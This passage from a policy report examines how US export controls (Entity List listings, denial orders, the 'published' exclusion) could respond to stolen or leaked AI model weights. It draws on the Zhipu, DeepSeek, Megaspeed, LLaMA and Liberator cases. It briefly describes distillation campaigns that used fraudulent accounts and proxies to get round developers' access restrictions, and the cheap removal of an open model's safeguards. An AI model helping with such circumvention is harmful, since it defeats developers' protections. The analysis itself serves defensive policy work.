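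For a Chinese company, a listing would add fairly little to the existing controls on advanced chips, which already need a licence for China. It would mainly add restrictions on ordinary servers, software and other EAR99 goods. The company could also try to rent chips abroad. However, as Morrison Foerster explains, since November 2026 exporters have needed licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies.

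BIS would also have less time to act. Jinhua spent the 917 days before its listing building a factory, so BIS could still stop it shortly before full production. Someone who stole weights could start using them the same day, and after 917 days the weights would probably have little value left as a secret.

### Temporary denial orders

A temporary denial order is quicker than a listing because the committee does not have to vote on it. Under eCFR's *§ 766.24 Temporary denials*, BIS asks the Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Enforcement to suspend a party's export privileges, and must show that the public interest requires the suspension to stop an "imminent violation".

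BIS can establish that a violation is imminent by showing either that it is about to happen or that the party's past conduct makes more violations likely, for example because that conduct was deliberate and covert. BIS does not have to predict a date. The published order must explain why the Assistant Secretary issued it without a hearing.

BIS can ask to renew the order any number of times. Each renewal normally lasts up to 180 days, or up to a year if BIS sees a pattern of repeated violations. The party can oppose a renewal or appeal at any time, but an appeal does not suspend the order. An administrative law judge then has ten working days to recommend a decision, and the Under Secretary has five more to decide.

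On 7 June 2022 the Assistant Secretary issued a temporary denial order, effective immediately, against three American companies that shared a rented mailbox: Quicksilver Manufacturing, Rapid Cut and US Prototype. Customers had sent them drawings for satellite, rocket and defence prototypes. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary Denial Order Issued for Illegal Export* (2022), the companies sent the drawings to manufacturers in China for 3D printing without the customers' knowledge or the necessary licences.

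The order could not bring back the drawings, and someone soon tried to get around it. The second renewal, in the Federal Register (2023), describes a person in China who used a Rapid Cut email address to tell customers to cancel their orders and place them with a Chinese company. The three companies replied that this person worked for the Chinese company, not for them.

Denial orders cover some conduct that a listing does not, including the named party's own dealings in an item. The 2023 order also barred everyone else from acquiring covered items from the three companies once those items had been exported. Similar terms could make it unlawful to buy stolen weights from the thief.

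BIS had by then limited the order to items on the Commerce Control List. It left out EAR99 items because they generally need no licence for China and were not involved in the violations under investigation. An order with the same limit would not cover weights classified as EAR99. BIS could write a broader order, as it did in 2022, but it might lack evidence of an imminent violation if the thief only ran the model for his own business.

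A listing could help supply that evidence. If BIS listed the thief and he then tried to obtain American servers through a front company without a licence, the attempt would be a violation that BIS could cite to justify a denial order covering the weights too.

BIS also uses these orders against people abroad. In August 2022 it named Hans De Geetere and his company, Knokke-Heist Support Corporation Management. The Federal Register (2026) published a decision on their appeal in May 2026. Outside the United States, an order's effect depends largely on whether suppliers, banks and customers are willing to ignore it.

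### The suspended rule on affiliates

A listed company can try to buy what it needs through a subsidiary with a different name. BIS tried to prevent this with its Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025. The rule extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own 50 per cent or more, directly or indirectly. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) notes that the listed parties' stakes are added together. If one listed company owned 30 per cent of a data-centre operator and another owned 20 per cent, the restrictions would apply to the operator. If its owners faced different restrictions, the strictest would apply.

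The rule was in force for six weeks before BIS suspended it on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China. In *White House Announces One Year Suspension of Export Controls Affiliates Rule* (2025), Paul, Weiss expected the suspension to cover affiliates of listed companies from every country, not just China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended it until 10 January 2027.

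DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the two countries' truce. China made a matching concession on 9 November, when its commerce ministry said it would suspend export controls on 16 American entities for another two months (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026). A measure against a Chinese company that had stolen weights could become part of the same bargaining.

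During the suspension, suppliers do not have to treat a listed thief's subsidiary as listed just because the thief owns it. A supplier still needs a licence if it knows the goods will go on to the listed parent, and the committee can add the subsidiary by name. But BIS has to find each subsidiary first, and the thief can set up another. Even if the rule returns in January, it will not cover a company that the thief controls through a friend or a minority stake.

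## Chinese AI companies and the Entity List: Zhipu, DeepSeek and Megaspeed

Fujian Jinhua still needed American machines when BIS put it on the Entity List. An AI developer that already has chips and a working model would lose less if American supplies stopped. BIS's recent decisions about AI companies are therefore a better guide to how a listing would affect a holder of stolen weights, although none of them involved stolen weights. BIS listed the Chinese developer Zhipu in January 2025 and the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed in November 2026. It has held off on listing DeepSeek, another Chinese developer.

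### Zhipu since January 2025

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is a Beijing company that develops the GLM AI models. On 16 January 2025 BIS added ten Zhipu companies to the Entity List. BIS said in the Federal Register that they advance China's "military modernization" by developing and integrating advanced AI. The rule required a licence for every item subject to the EAR, with a presumption of refusal. BIS did not allege in the rule that Zhipu had taken American technology.

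Alan Estevez, who then ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in the bureau's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025) that the day's changes to the list sent "a clear message that there are consequences" for supporting China's military modernisation. Zhipu responded that the listing would not have a big impact on its business, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist*.

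Zhipu kept releasing models. In August 2026 it released GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model. A Chinese state news site's *Zhipu AI presenta el GLM-5.3-Flash con 100 000 chips chinos* (2026) reported that the model scored 57 on an index of AI ability, level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, at about a fortieth of the price. Before the release, the model had been available under a false name on two international platforms, where developers ran more than 60 trillion tokens through it. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that anyone could download the larger GLM-5.3 by October. GLM-5.4 followed on 23 November.

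In September 2026 an American developer reported that one of these models, Zhipu's newest open-weight release, could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. It did so about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cite this finding in a joint report and add that anyone could remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Twenty months after its listing, Zhipu had given the public the kind of capability that officials fear a theft would release.

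Investors were not deterred either. On 15 June 2026, the first trading day after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, Zhipu's Hong Kong shares rose as much as 48 per cent. The financial news site 金融界's *智谱一度飙升48%* (2026) attributed the rise to the market's expectation that Chinese customers would switch from Claude to Chinese models. In September Zhipu raised about $5 billion, about $2 billion from selling shares and $3 billion from convertible bonds, according to TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026).

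Zhipu has also obtained Chinese-made chips. TechNode's *Zhipu's API User Base Nears 7 Million* (2026) reported in August that Zhipu had switched on more than 50,000 of them to meet demand. Later that month, Zhipu said GLM-5.3-Flash ran entirely on 100,000 Chinese chips. If each had 100 gigabytes of memory, twenty could hold this report's example two-terabyte model, and all 100,000 could hold 5,000 copies. Engineers would have to adapt a stolen American model to these chips, but Zhipu already does this work for its own models and planned to spend some of the $5 billion on it.

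### How much the listing constrained Zhipu

Because a listing restricts only suppliers, investors could still buy Zhipu's shares and customers could still use its products. Even an American business can download a GLM model without violating the listing. A thief already selling a service based on stolen weights could likewise keep many of his customers. Zhipu could also buy Chinese chips, at least for running its models, whereas Jinhua had relied on a few suppliers that were hard to replace.

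Zhipu restricted sales of its subscription for programmers and reopened them at the end of July 2026 only after raising the price, which suggests that it lacked the computing power to meet demand. Its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, was due in November 2026 but did not appear. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, cites a person familiar with the matter who blamed the delay partly on American developers' better defences against distillation. The same person said that BIS's November 2026 rule on chips in foreign data centres could push the launch into 2027.

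Neither of these causes was Zhipu's placement on the Entity List. The second also suggests that Zhipu was still counting on American chips abroad almost two years after BIS added it to the list.

Zhipu might have grown faster without the listing, so its growth doesn't show that the listing failed. The listing's effect is also hard to separate from that of the chip controls, because advanced American chips already needed a licence for export to China. Chinese state support may have covered some of the cost. According to the House committees, leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with help from state investment funds and subsidised computing.

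Zhipu also differs from a company that relies on one stolen model, because its researchers can improve its models every few months. A listing might do more damage to a thief without such a team by deterring foreign partners, but the thief could still run the stolen model. The Zhipu case best supports this last point, since it shows that a listed company in China can run large models for millions of users.

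### DeepSeek and the listings on hold

DeepSeek became famous in early 2025 for models that rivalled American ones at a much lower reported cost. A senior State Department official told Reuters that year that the company had supported China's military and intelligence operations. BIS had cited similar grounds for listing Zhipu.

In 2025, an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, but the Trump administration held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Reuters reported this on 17 June 2026, citing people familiar with the matter. A listing normally follows such an approval (Stan 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). The companies included CXMT, a memory chip maker like Jinhua.

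Responding the same day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that China opposed using the Entity List to suppress Chinese companies and urged the United States to stop "weaponizing" trade and technology, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). The newspaper, which is close to the Chinese government, also quoted an expert who called the reported delay a positive signal for US-China relations.

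By early December 2026, at least eleven months after the committee's approval, BIS did not appear to have listed DeepSeek. American security agencies accused the company in September of copying the abilities of American models, but it was not among the companies BIS listed in November.

The committee's approval has no effect on suppliers until BIS publishes the entry. In the meantime, a supplier can send DeepSeek ordinary servers and other EAR99 goods without a licence unless another rule forbids it. The delay also weakens the government's legal position if DeepSeek steals an American model's weights before the entry is published. The copying would not count as an export to a listed party, whereas the same theft by Zhipu would.

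### Megaspeed: at least 694 days from inquiry to listing

Megaspeed rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. US authorities suspected it of routing restricted Nvidia chips to buyers in China. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said on 16 November 2026 that Commerce had opened its inquiry in 2024 after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity.

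In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) notes that Justice had asked Commerce for the case, and that Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List on 10 November 2026.

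BIS published the listing on 25 November. The inquiry began in 2024, but the two departments did not say in which month, so it took between 694 and 1,059 days, or roughly 23 to 35 months. About 17 of those months came after the visit in June 2025. The last step took only 15 days, from 10 November to the listing, during heavy press coverage. The coverage may have hurried officials, though nothing in the public record proves it.

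BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS did not state in the rule that a diversion took place, and that no criminal charges against Megaspeed were publicly known. After a theft of weights, BIS could use the same wording to list a company it had good reason to suspect of planning to use or resell the stolen weights, even if it could not yet prove who had taken them.

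One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said Singapore was running its own inquiry and had earlier found no basis to prosecute Huang further, because the chips had only passed through the country. Both responses appear in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Even a friendly government may be investigating different offences under different laws, so BIS cannot assume it will seize equipment or files on request.

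Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed long before any listing required it to. A big American supplier has reason to drop a customer once investigators start asking about it, and a cloud company that learned it might be hosting stolen weights would probably do the same. But other suppliers may not know about an inquiry until BIS publishes a name.

### The distillation campaigns

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, is the closest thing to theft of model capabilities that the US government has publicly confronted. Just Security describes disclosures by American developers in February 2026. Anthropic said that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

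The White House made a similar accusation in April 2026 and promised to share information with American developers. The State Department asked its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments, according to TechRadar. In September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

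The agencies said the companies hid their activity by sending requests through cloud providers and resellers that conceal the user's identity, and through a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". Teams of developers shared premium subscriptions that their companies had bought in bulk. When an American developer blocked one route, software automatically switched to another.

China's embassy in Washington called the White House's April claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Reuters reported in November that in talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. The US government's September advisory also describes distillation as legitimate and useful in AI research, but the US objects to the false accounts, the scale and the breach of the developers' terms of use.

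The House committees wanted the government to go further. Their joint report, published in November 2026 after a seven-month investigation, found that much of China's apparent progress in AI depended on capabilities extracted from American models. One of its five groups of recommendations is to "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction". That group takes up about one of the twelve pages of recommendations, compared with about five for the group on sharing threat information and strengthening defences.

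The Entity List is one possible way to penalize companies for distillation. BIS can list a company for conduct that does not violate the EAR, so it would not have to prove that a model's answers are exports. Zhipu was already on the list when the advisory named it, and the committee had approved adding DeepSeek. In November BIS listed Alibaba's subsidiary over chips. None of these listings cites distillation.

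### How distillation differs from stealing weights

A thief who copies a weights file immediately has the whole model, including abilities the developer never offered to the public, while a distiller has only a collection of the model's answers. If each of the 16 million exchanges with Claude produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the 17 trillion needed to train a one-trillion-parameter model to the old 4E091 threshold. Training on good answers can improve a model a great deal, but the distiller still needs its own base model, engineers and chips.

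Distillation also takes place through the developer's own service over weeks or months, so the developer has a chance to detect it and close the accounts involved. Someone who has stolen the weights doesn't need an account. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, argued that distilled models may not keep their abilities over time as detection improves (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The delay to GLM-5.5 gives his argument some support. But distillers can switch to another developer's models. Moonshot reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, 2026).

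Copying a weights file to a foreign server is an export and probably breaks computer-intrusion and trade-secret laws. A distiller receives only the model's answers, and the dispute over the June 2026 letter to Anthropic did not settle whether using a model online involves any export. The clearest claim against a distiller is therefore breach of contract. Using false accounts may also be fraud, but a trade-secret claim is harder to make when the developer sells such answers to the public.

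These differences make the distillation dispute a limited guide to handling a theft. The government has mostly responded to distillation with warnings and shared information, which help because developers can still block further requests. After a theft, a warning could help other developers protect their own weights, but it would not affect the copy already taken.

### What slows a listing

The table sets out the delays in the cases with known dates. They run from different starting points, so they are not a ranking.

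| Company | Starting point | Outcome | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujian Jinhua | Taiwanese prosecutors file charges, August 2017 | Listed October 2018 | 425 days |
| Megaspeed | Commerce opens its inquiry, 2024 | Listed November 2026 | 694 to 1,059 days |
| Megaspeed | BIS agents visit, June 2025 | Listed November 2026 | About 17 months |
| DeepSeek | Committee approves the listing, 2025 | Apparently not listed by early December 2026 | At least 11 months |

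Investigators had to trace chips through several companies and countries, which probably explains much of the first year or so of the Megaspeed case. It is a weaker explanation for the 17 months after the visit, because BIS needed only reasonable cause to believe there was a significant risk, and it ultimately did not claim to have proved a diversion. The criminal case may have mattered more. Prosecutors sometimes ask other agencies to wait so that a suspect does not destroy evidence or flee, although Megaspeed had known about the inquiry since at least June 2025.

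Disagreement between departments does not seem to have been the main obstacle in any of these cases. The committee needs only a majority to add a company, and it approved more than 100 in 2025. Its members may have argued for a long time over some companies before the formal vote, but no public account of the DeepSeek or Megaspeed decisions describes such a dispute.

Diplomacy caused the clearest delay. The administration did not act against DeepSeek even after the evidence had satisfied the committee. But in November 2026, while its trade truce with Beijing was still in force, it listed an Alibaba subsidiary and restricted Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres, so the truce does not rule out every measure against a Chinese company. Listing seven businesses in Southeast Asia may have seemed less provocative than listing DeepSeek and more than 100 others.

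The main obstacle to a listing after a theft of weights would depend on the thief. If an unknown criminal group took the file, BIS would have to wait for investigators to find a name or an address. If the evidence pointed to a leading Chinese developer within a week, the committee could vote the same day. The President's advisers would then have to decide whether a listing was worth a dispute with Beijing, given that it wouldn't stop the stolen copy from being used.

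## Leaks to the public: the LLaMA weights and 3D-printed gun files

An Entity List entry restricts one named holder. If a thief posts the weights for anyone to download, thousands of people may soon have them, and the EAR may no longer apply to the file, because they exclude published material. Two earlier cases give some idea of what would follow. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA language models online, and nobody used export law against the leak. In May 2013 the State Department used export law against a group that had posted files for 3D-printing a pistol, and the dispute lasted for years.

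### What counts as published

Unclassified technology or software is published, and therefore outside the EAR, once it is available to the public without restrictions on further sharing. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* lists five ways in which this can happen:

1. Subscriptions that anyone can buy or obtain.
2. Libraries and other collections open to the public.
3. Unlimited distribution at conferences, trade shows and similar events that interested members of the public can generally attend.
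4. Unlimited distribution in any other form, including posting on a public website.
5. Sending a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to editors, conference organisers or certain researchers, with the intention of making it public if they accept it.

The list is not exhaustive, as the Bureau of Industry and Security explained when it proposed the current wording in 2015. The exclusion covers both technology and software, so the dispute over whether model weights are technology or software doesn't matter here.

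The file must actually be available to the public. In its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2016), BIS treats a doctoral thesis as unpublished if the author's university holds it but does not make it readily available in its library. By the same reasoning, weights that circulate in an invitation-only forum or that a thief offers to a few chosen buyers remain subject to the EAR. A thief who sold copies to anyone willing to pay might meet the first example on the list, if the buyers were free to pass the file on.

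The other condition is that sharing is unrestricted. BIS said in 2015 that copyright does not count as a restriction, so a developer cannot keep a leaked file under the EAR by claiming copyright. BIS did not say whether a contract counts. Developers often give researchers weights under a licence that forbids passing them on, and weights shared only on those terms are probably not published. But the licence binds only the people who agreed to it, not someone who downloads a leaked copy from a stranger.

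Section 734.7 makes two exceptions. Paragraph (b) keeps some published encryption software subject to the EAR unless its source code meets further conditions. Paragraph (c) keeps certain published gun files subject to the EAR. Neither paragraph mentions model weights.

### Files posted without the owner's consent

Section 734.7 does not specify who has to make the material public. A commenter in the 2015 consultation said that the definition did not seem to deal with information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) agreed in its 2016 final rule, but added that "other laws and regulations" address such cases. Another commenter called internet posting a loophole, because a website can be obscure and the rule sets no minimum time for the file to stay up. A third warned of deliberate abuse. BIS kept the definition and confirmed that anything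 published under section 734.7 is not subject to the EAR.

A lawyer could read this exchange broadly or narrowly. On the broad reading, a leaked file is published as soon as the public can download it, however it got there. The wording supports this, since the general test and the internet example depend only on whether the file is available. BIS did make the sender's intention matter in the fifth example, which suggests it could have added such a condition elsewhere if it had wanted one. Its answer to the commenter also makes most sense if trade-secret and computer-crime law, rather than export law, are supposed to deal with the person who posted the file.

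On the narrow reading, BIS conceded only that the definition does not address unauthorised posting, which leaves open whether such posting ends the export control. A court might be reluctant to let a thief end the control by posting the stolen weights, since the posting is a second wrong.

The broad reading seems stronger. It also fits the purpose of the exclusion, which Harvard Law Review links to First Amendment values of free access to information. Someone who finds a file on a public website usually cannot tell whether the owner agreed to its release. Under the narrow reading, they would risk breaking export law by sending it to a friend in Canada.

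However, this means a thief may make stolen weights legally safer for others to use by posting them publicly. Suppose he first sends the weights to a Russian military-intelligence unit without a licence. General Prohibition 10 then applies to a cloud company that knowingly stores the file. If he later posts the weights publicly, the posted file is no longer subject to the EAR, so the prohibition, which covers only items subject to the EAR, does not apply to it. He remains liable for the first transfer.

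### The State Department's stricter approach

The State Department's weapons controls, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), also cover technical data about weapons. On the day BIS proposed its definition of "published", State proposed a definition of the equivalent term, "public domain", and took almost the opposite view of unauthorised releases. Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms* (2015) said that anyone who wants to make controlled technical data public must first get approval from State, the Defense Department or another authorised official. State said it was only making an existing requirement explicit.

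| Question | BIS's definition in the EAR | State's 2015 proposal for the ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Does public release depend on government approval? | No | Yes |
| Does material stay controlled if someone posts it without approval? | No, if it meets the definition of published | Yes |
| Is it a violation to pass the posted material on? | No, if it meets the definition of published | Only if the person knows that the release was unauthorised |

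The knowledge test in State's proposal would have suited leaks well. A person who shared a file that was already online, without knowing that its original release was unauthorised, would have broken no rule. If officials then notified that person, any further sharing would have been a violation. After a leak, the government could have sent such notices to the largest websites first.

BIS reported thirty comments opposing a provision in State's proposed definition that its own definition lacked, almost certainly the approval requirement. It declined to answer them because they concerned another department's rules. The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms* (2016) adopted new definitions of "export" and several related terms but left "public domain" for a later rulemaking. In any case, the ITAR would cover a model's weights only if they contained technical data about a weapon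 or otherwise fell within State's list of military items, and the weights of most general models probably do not.

### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Meta gave the weights to approved researchers under a licence that ruled out commercial use, and did not put them on a public website.

On 3 March, seven days after the announcement, a user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent of the weights. A torrent lets people download a file in pieces from one another's computers, so it does not depend on any single website. Someone then suggested adding the torrent link to Meta's page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

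At two bytes per parameter, the largest LLaMA model took up about 130 gigabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could transfer that in less than two minutes, and an ordinary home connection of 100 megabits per second in about three hours. Within about ten days of the leak, programmers were running a compressed version of the smallest model on laptops.

Meta continued to give researchers access and told reporters that it still thought its approach balanced responsibility and openness. It also sent copyright takedown requests to websites that hosted the weights or helped people download them, including GitHub and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. American law protects a website from liability for its users' copyright infringement if it removes the material promptly after a notice, so large sites usually comply. Meta could therefore get copies removed quickly, even though it is unsettled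 whether copyright covers weights, which a computer produces during training. The requests removed some copies but not the torrent, which had no central host that Meta could contact.

On 6 June, 95 days after the leak, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They were the chairman and senior Republican of the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. They criticised Meta for releasing such a capable model with so little protection against misuse, and asked how it had assessed the risks beforehand and what it had done since the leak. Six weeks later Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download and for most companies to use commercially.

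No export action against Meta, the person who posted the torrent or any website is publicly known. BIS would have had little legal basis for one. The Commerce Control List had no entry for model weights in 2023, so the unpublished file was probably EAR99, and on the broad reading of section 734.7 it was no longer subject to the EAR once the torrent appeared. The later control, 4E091, would not have covered it either, because its threshold was about 180 times higher than the compute used to train the model. Meta trained the 65-billion-parameter model on about 1.4 trillion tokens, which took 6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.5 × 10^23, operations.

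Officials also had no urgent reason to act, because LLaMA was weaker than models the public could already use online. They might try much harder to contain a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. But they would have no more time, because a torrent spreads faster when more people want the file, and more people would want a dangerous frontier model.

### The Liberator pistol files

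Defense Distributed is a Texas group founded by Cody Wilson, a campaigner for unrestricted access to guns. In early May 2013 it posted computer files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made almost entirely of printed plastic. On 8 May the State Department's export-compliance office told the group by letter that the Liberator files and several others might be technical data under the ITAR, and that it should remove them from public access until the department ruled on their status.

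Defense Distributed took the files down. By its own count, people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. Users had also put copies on other sites, including The Pirate Bay, a torrent site outside the United States, and those copies stayed online.

The letter resembles the one Commerce sent to Anthropic thirteen years later. Both went to a single American recipient that officials could easily find, and both recipients complied quickly while disputing the government's position. But only Anthropic and its cloud partners had copies of its models. Defense Distributed had already given its files away, so its compliance affected only one of many sources.

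The State Department then took almost two years to rule on the files. Defense Distributed sued in May 2015, shortly before it got an answer, arguing among other things that the department was censoring speech. A federal judge in Texas refused to let it post the files while the case continued. In 2016 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit upheld that refusal by two votes to one, without deciding whether the files were protected speech. The majority reasoned that waiting would harm the group only temporarily if it won, while any files it posted in the meantime would stay online for good, and foreign websites would go on offering them, even if it lost.

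That argument is strong for files that are still private, such as closed weights before a leak, but much weaker for the Liberator files, which the public already had.

### The settlement and the move to Commerce

In June 2018 the government changed its position and agreed to let Defense Distributed publish the files and to pay nearly $40,000 of the group's costs. The group put them back online on 27 July. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued, and on 31 July a federal judge in Seattle, Robert Lasnik, temporarily blocked the permission.

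In a later order Lasnik pointed out that the export rules kept the files off the internet but did not stop Americans from mailing or emailing them to one another inside the United States. Wilson began selling copies to American customers the same week. Export law likewise does not stop one American from giving leaked weights to another inside the country.

In January 2020 the two departments published rules that moved export control of most non-military guns from State to Commerce. Under the EAR's ordinary definition of published material, the gun files would then have been free of control once someone posted them. BIS added paragraph (c) to section 734.7 to prevent this. In March 2020 another federal judge in Seattle, Richard Jones, blocked the transfer of the gun files. It went ahead only after the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled against the states in April 2021.

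Paragraph (c) keeps a file subject to the EAR if it meets three conditions. The file must be software or technology for producing a firearm, or a firearm's frame or receiver, that the Commerce Control List covers under one of four codes. Someone must have posted it on the internet in an electronic format, such as G-code, which controls a machine tool's movements. And it must be "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer, machine tool or other equipment that can use it to make the frame, the receiver or the whole gun.

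The paragraph applies no matter who posted the file or whether the designer agreed. It therefore resolves the question BIS left to other laws in 2016, but only for this narrow class of files. It does not cover a drawing or description that a person would have to turn into machine instructions. The paragraph came almost seven years after the State Department's letter, and it gave BIS no way to remove the copies already on foreign sites.

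### A similar clause for weights

Under ECRA, BIS could write a paragraph (d) for model weights without the usual notice and comment. In drafting it, BIS would face two problems that it did not face with gun files.

A clause for weights would need a matching entry on the Commerce Control List. Paragraph (c) restricts gun files in practice because the List already requires licences for guns and the technology to make them. If BIS added a similar paragraph for weights today, a leaked file would stay subject to the EAR but would probably still be EAR99, and people could send it to most of the world without a licence. Only General Prohibition 10 and the restrictions on embargoed places, listed companies and prohibited uses would still apply. To require a licence for ordinary downloads, BIS would also have to restore something like 4E091.

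BIS would also have to decide whether the developer's consent matters. A clause modelled closely on paragraph (c) would cover every posted weights file above some level of capability. American companies would then need a licence before releasing such a model with open weights, while Chinese developers such as Zhipu went on publishing theirs. A clause limited to weights posted without the developer's permission would not affect open-weight releases, but people who download a file may not know where it came from, especially if someone has renamed or fine-tuned the model. Drawing on State's 2015 proposal, BIS could make it a violation for people to pass on weights only if they know the weights were leaked, and then publish a notice naming the model so that large companies could not claim ignorance.

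Such a clause would most affect American hosts. GitHub or Hugging Face would need a licence to let people abroad download the file, and would almost certainly remove it instead. They might remove it anyway after a copyright notice, as they did for Meta, but export law would add criminal penalties, would apply whether or not copyright covers weights, and would let the government act if the developer was slow to complain. Cloud companies would also have a reason to refuse customers who wanted to run the leaked model.

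The clause would do little to stop the weights from spreading by torrent. Most torrent programs upload pieces of a file to other users while they download it, so an American who downloaded the weights this way could be exporting them to dozens of countries without realising it. The knowledge test would protect those who had not heard about the leak. BIS could prosecute a few of those who had, but the torrent would keep working as long as enough people abroad shared it.

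Leaked weights are easier to control than gun files in one respect. Hobbyists can print a Liberator at home, but running the two-terabyte model takes ten or more data-centre chips. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 500 gigabytes and fits on three such chips, with some loss of quality. That is still beyond most households, so many of the people who downloaded the file would need to rent or buy hardware to use it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accordingly favours applying controls at the right chokepoints once weights are public.

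BIS would also need to protect people who study the leaked model to defend against it. A blanket licence requirement would stop an American security researcher from sending a copy to a colleague in London, while criminals shared it freely. A licence exception for approved research organisations could avoid this, but BIS would have to prepare it before a leak for it to help in the first days.

### Encryption code and the First Amendment

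A rule that requires a licence before publication is a prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before it is published. American courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional. They would apply that presumption to a clause on leaked weights only if they considered weights to be speech, and the closest precedents concern encryption.

In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. Export rules then treated encryption as a weapon, so he asked the State Department for permission to share his work. The department refused permission for both the source code and the academic paper describing it, according to a 2024 essay in Lawfare, an online journal of law and national security. Bernstein sued, and the district court held that the code and the paper were both speech.

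The government moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department in 1996, and Bernstein challenged the new rules too. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit held that the EAR's licensing system for encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint because it gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision, and gave applicants no prompt access to a court. The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew the panel's decision, so it is not binding. The government relaxed its encryption rules in early 2000, before the rehearing took place.

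Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for his course on computers and the law. The Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled in April 2000 that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that the government may regulate code for what it does if the government can show that the harm is real and that the regulation will directly and materially reduce it. The court sent the case back to the trial judge without deciding whether the encryption rules met that test.

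Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish programs that people can read. A weights file is a table of billions of numbers that nobody can read as an argument or an explanation, and the 2024 essay contends that weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a law against sending dangerous weights to others targets the capabilities they provide, not any message, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even on source code, which is far more expressive.

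Another Lawfare contributor disagrees, arguing that large language models are models of expressive activity, made from human language, and have a clear claim to be treated as pure speech. The government would then have to meet the strictest constitutional test. The contributor concedes that the point is contestable and that lawmakers could still regulate AI systems, though they would have to be more careful about exactly which part they regulate.

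The functional argument looks stronger for the weights themselves. A file is not speech just because it can produce speech, and someone who posts weights usually wants others to run the model, not to read its parameters. Still, the government might not win easily. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

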